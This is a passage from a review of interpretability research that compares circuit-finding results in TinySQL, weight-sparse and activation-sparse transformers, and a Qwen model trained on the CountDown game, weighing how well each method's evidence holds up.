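*TinySQL* (Harrasse, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder in steps. SQL is a language for querying databases. The model receives a description of a table and a request such as "Show me the salary from employees", and has to write "SELECT salary FROM employees". Each request has a single right answer, as in toy tasks, but the model also needs some understanding of English.

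Queries at the first of the five levels only select columns, and later levels add sorting, then counting and averaging, then filters, then queries that combine two tables. Another version of the dataset uses synonyms, so that a request for "earnings" refers to the column "salary". Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained language models with 33 million, about 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Unlike a toy model trained from scratch, these models already had abilities from pretraining.

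The simplest version allowed a shortcut. When names in the request matched those in the table, the smallest model took the table's name from the table description and the column names from the request, so it never had to connect the two. Harrasse and colleagues added the synonyms to prevent this. The model had solved the task as specified, which shows how a simplified task can leave out the computation researchers wanted to study.

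They searched for circuits with edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to copying activations between runs. It estimates the effect of each connection as:

(activation on altered prompt − activation on original prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that activation. Harrasse and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring connections in each batch of prompts and kept those that appeared consistently. They then ablated every attention head that was not on one of them. These are the results for the 33-million-parameter model, which has two layers of 16 heads, after training on the third level with synonyms:

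| Queries tested | Heads kept | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| level 1 | 19 | 97.6% |
| level 2 | 16 | 74.6% |
| level 3 | 18 | 78.3% |

These circuits keep at least half of the heads, so they do little to show where the computation happens. The number of heads did not grow with query difficulty, but the circuits captured less of what the model does on harder queries.

The method also worked less well on larger models, so testing it only on the smallest would have overstated how well it works. In the larger models, the highest-scoring connections mostly involved MLPs, so few heads qualified, and the circuits recovered only 5–10% of accuracy. Harrasse and colleagues then kept a whole layer whenever any of its heads mattered. This raised the figure to 82% for the 1-billion-parameter model, but a circuit that coarse explains little.

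To check the circuits, Harrasse and colleagues derived a second set from sparse autoencoders and measured how many heads the two sets shared. In the first layer, the overlap was 87.5%, 70%, 70% and 50% in four comparisons, against 53%, 75%, 55% and 36% for random circuits. They describe the agreement as consistently better than chance, but in the second comparison it was slightly worse. There, edge attribution patching had kept 12 of the layer's 16 heads, so three-quarters of any random selection would be expected to match.

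The circuits also depended on the kind of ablation. Replacing each head's activation with its average produced smaller circuits than setting it to zero, but these smaller circuits did about as well as random circuits of the same size. Activation patching gave noticeably different results for prompts of the same type. This could mean that the model uses several mechanisms for one type of query, as Franco and colleagues found for indirect object identification, or that the measurements are noisy.

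### Language models with few connections

*TinySQL* simplifies the task and leaves the network dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained transformers to predict ordinary Python code and simplified the network by allowing each neuron only a few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

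They then wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it when all other activations were replaced with their averages. A part counted as good enough at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

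They averaged over the whole range of training text. Wang and colleagues had averaged over sentences with the same structure as the task, which preserves information common to those sentences even outside the circuit. Averaging over all kinds of code removes more of that information, so it is a stricter test.

Gao and colleagues found that circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. They measured size by counting the weights that connect neurons and channels. A channel is a single number in the residual stream or in a head's query, key or value vector. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model had no equally good backup elsewhere.

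The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works like this:

1. The first MLP produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the signal for "any quotation mark" as its key and the signal for the type of mark as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the output.

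The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that researchers could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Predicting where a circuit fails

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over all the text so far, averaging a signal for opening brackets. A later head compares this average with a threshold. Wen and colleagues had shown that almost even attention can be enough for bracket tasks.

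An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model treats an average above 0.15 as a nested list. After ten tokens, one opening bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model gets both cases right. After 40 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.05, and the model mistakes a nested list for a flat one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested.

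Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions on the full sparse model, which is good evidence that the explanation is correct for that model. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, but this is only suggestive, since dense models could lose track of long lists for other reasons.

These examples are not typical of the whole model. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each in detail. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao acknowledges in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that neurons and connections picked at random are much harder to understand than those in the published circuits. More encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports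 that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which was not true of Pythia-70M, a dense model.

Gao also compares the new circuits with the one in GPT-2 small. That circuit has over two dozen heads of 64 channels each, whereas his team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison overstates the gain because it counts every channel in a GPT-2 head, whether or not the task needs it. The behaviours are also different. The 16-fold figure is fairer because it comes from applying the same method to a sparse and a dense model.

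Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models. The DeepMind team doubts the approach for the same reason, seeing no sign that interpretable models will become efficient enough.

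To get around this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with an existing dense one, translating between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker on a task about colons and line breaks. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

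### Language models with few active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restricted activity instead of connections. Their five-layer model learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but after the ReLU only the eight with the highest activations stay on:

MLP output = V_out · Top8(ReLU(V_in x))

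The output is always a sum of at most eight vectors from a known list. For an ordinary language model, researchers have no such list to compare with the features a tool finds.

To test whether people could understand the neurons, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the text that activated it most, then use the description to guess which of 20 new excerpts would activate the neuron. The guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same prediction loss and 67% for a dense model with equally wide layers. Guessing at random gives 50%. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss.

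The circuits were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. With all but eleven neurons set to zero, the model kept 95% of that probability. In 14 of 15 further examples, circuits of at most 50 neurons met the same standard, with a median size of 12. Zero is a natural replacement value because most neurons are off most of the time.

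Each of these circuits explains one prediction, whereas the circuits in weight-sparse models explain a task. Removing the 11 neurons left "eat" with about a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons can partly replace them. The circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they do not explain how attention, which was not sparse in this model, moves information between words.

The model is more useful for testing tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one MLP, with 8,192 features of which eight could be active at once, so it could have found the right answer. But the average cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest feature was only 0.47, compared with about 0.24 for random directions and 1 for a perfect match. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.71.

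This is stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than their known problems in ordinary models, where the true features are open to dispute. It fits the pentagon example, in which a sparse description of an activation can be accurate and still include the wrong feature. The transcoder has more information, because two sets of features that reproduce the same outputs may differ in how they depend on the input. Still, even 0.71 is far from an exact match.

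Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons, and one responded to body parts, time expressions and other unrelated things. So compressing many specialised neurons into a smaller layer produces polysemantic neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. It remains open whether polysemantic neurons in ordinary language models arise the same way.

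### A reasoning model trained on one game

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and often check their own work. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this checking in Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it further on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 20, 14 and 40 can reach 28 with 40 × 14 / 20.

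Training rewarded correct answers and a required format. Models trained this way tend to write with less variety, which is usually a drawback. As a result, the model here listed its attempts in sequence, each followed by "(this works)" or a note such as "(not 28)". Lee and colleagues could therefore examine the activations just before every verdict, which would be hard if the model worded its checks differently each time.

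The researchers studied the mechanism from both ends. Near the output, a linear probe on the activations predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model had found a solution. They used the probe to find MLP neurons that promote words such as "success" or the Chinese for "failed". Turning off the neurons linked to success made "this works" less likely, but the model still chose it.

They expected attention heads near the input to compare each result with the target, since the target appears in the prompt. When the model reached a correct answer, 33 of the 576 heads gave the target at least 10% of their attention. With these heads turned off, the model almost always rejected correct answers and kept searching. Turning off three of them, all in the same layer, had nearly the same effect and silenced most of the success neurons.

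The three heads are only part of the mechanism, and Lee and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Ranking the heads in other ways led to other small sets whose ablation also disabled the checking. This is a weaker form of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found in XOR networks, because the ablations show only that the model needs these heads, not what each one computes.

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on the original Qwen model and on a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, giving both a few solved examples of the game. In the original model, turning off all 33 heads still worked, but turning off the three heads had less effect. Further training may have concentrated an existing mechanism in fewer heads. In the larger model, they had to turn off 351 of 1,920 heads, and even then it usually rejected the correct answer at first but soon corrected itself. Using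 the game made the model's writing regular enough to study, but the mechanism they found was much smaller than the one in the general reasoning model.

This approach also depends on the answer being in the prompt. A model that checks a historical claim against facts stored in its weights has no target number to attend to and may use a different mechanism.

### Comparing the settings

| Setting | Task and data | Size | What researchers could check | What they gave up |
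|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TinySQL* (Harrasse and colleagues) | English requests turned into database queries, at five levels | 33 million to 1 billion parameters | how much accuracy a circuit keeps, and whether two methods agree | a complete list of inputs; circuits were large |
| Weight-sparse transformers (Gao and colleagues) | Python code, with 20 two-way choices | up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | each connection in a circuit, and predicted failures | efficiency, by a factor of 100 to 1,000 |
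| Sparse Transformer (Korznikov and colleagues) | children's stories | 5 layers with 8,192 neurons each | whether tools recover the known MLP vectors | most of the range of language; attention stays unexplained |
| CountDown model (Lee and colleagues) | one arithmetic game | 3 billion parameters | which heads the model needs to accept a correct answer | variety in its reasoning; a full circuit |

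In these experiments, restricting the network improved readability more than restricting the task did. The sparse models learned to predict Python code or children's stories rather than do a single task, yet some of their circuits had only about a dozen parts. Researchers found less complete circuits in ordinary pretrained models fine-tuned on database queries or a number game. The results from Draye and colleagues' sparse version of GPT-2 fit this pattern. The settings differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion, and a better test would train a weight-sparse model on the database queries.

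A readable circuit need not be the only possible solution. Gao and colleagues point out that the same number of nonzero weights can be arranged in more ways in a larger model. So the number of possible solutions can grow while each circuit gets easier to read. Korznikov and colleagues trained all 35 of their models from the same random seed, so their results cannot show whether another seed would produce the same neurons.

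Sparse models make it easier to search for rival explanations. A researcher could test every subset of the 12 nodes in the string-closing circuit, as Yavuz did with sets of 12 neurons. That would miss any rival that uses nodes outside the circuit. To look for those, she could exclude some of the original nodes, rerun the circuit search, and see whether it finds another circuit that works just as well.
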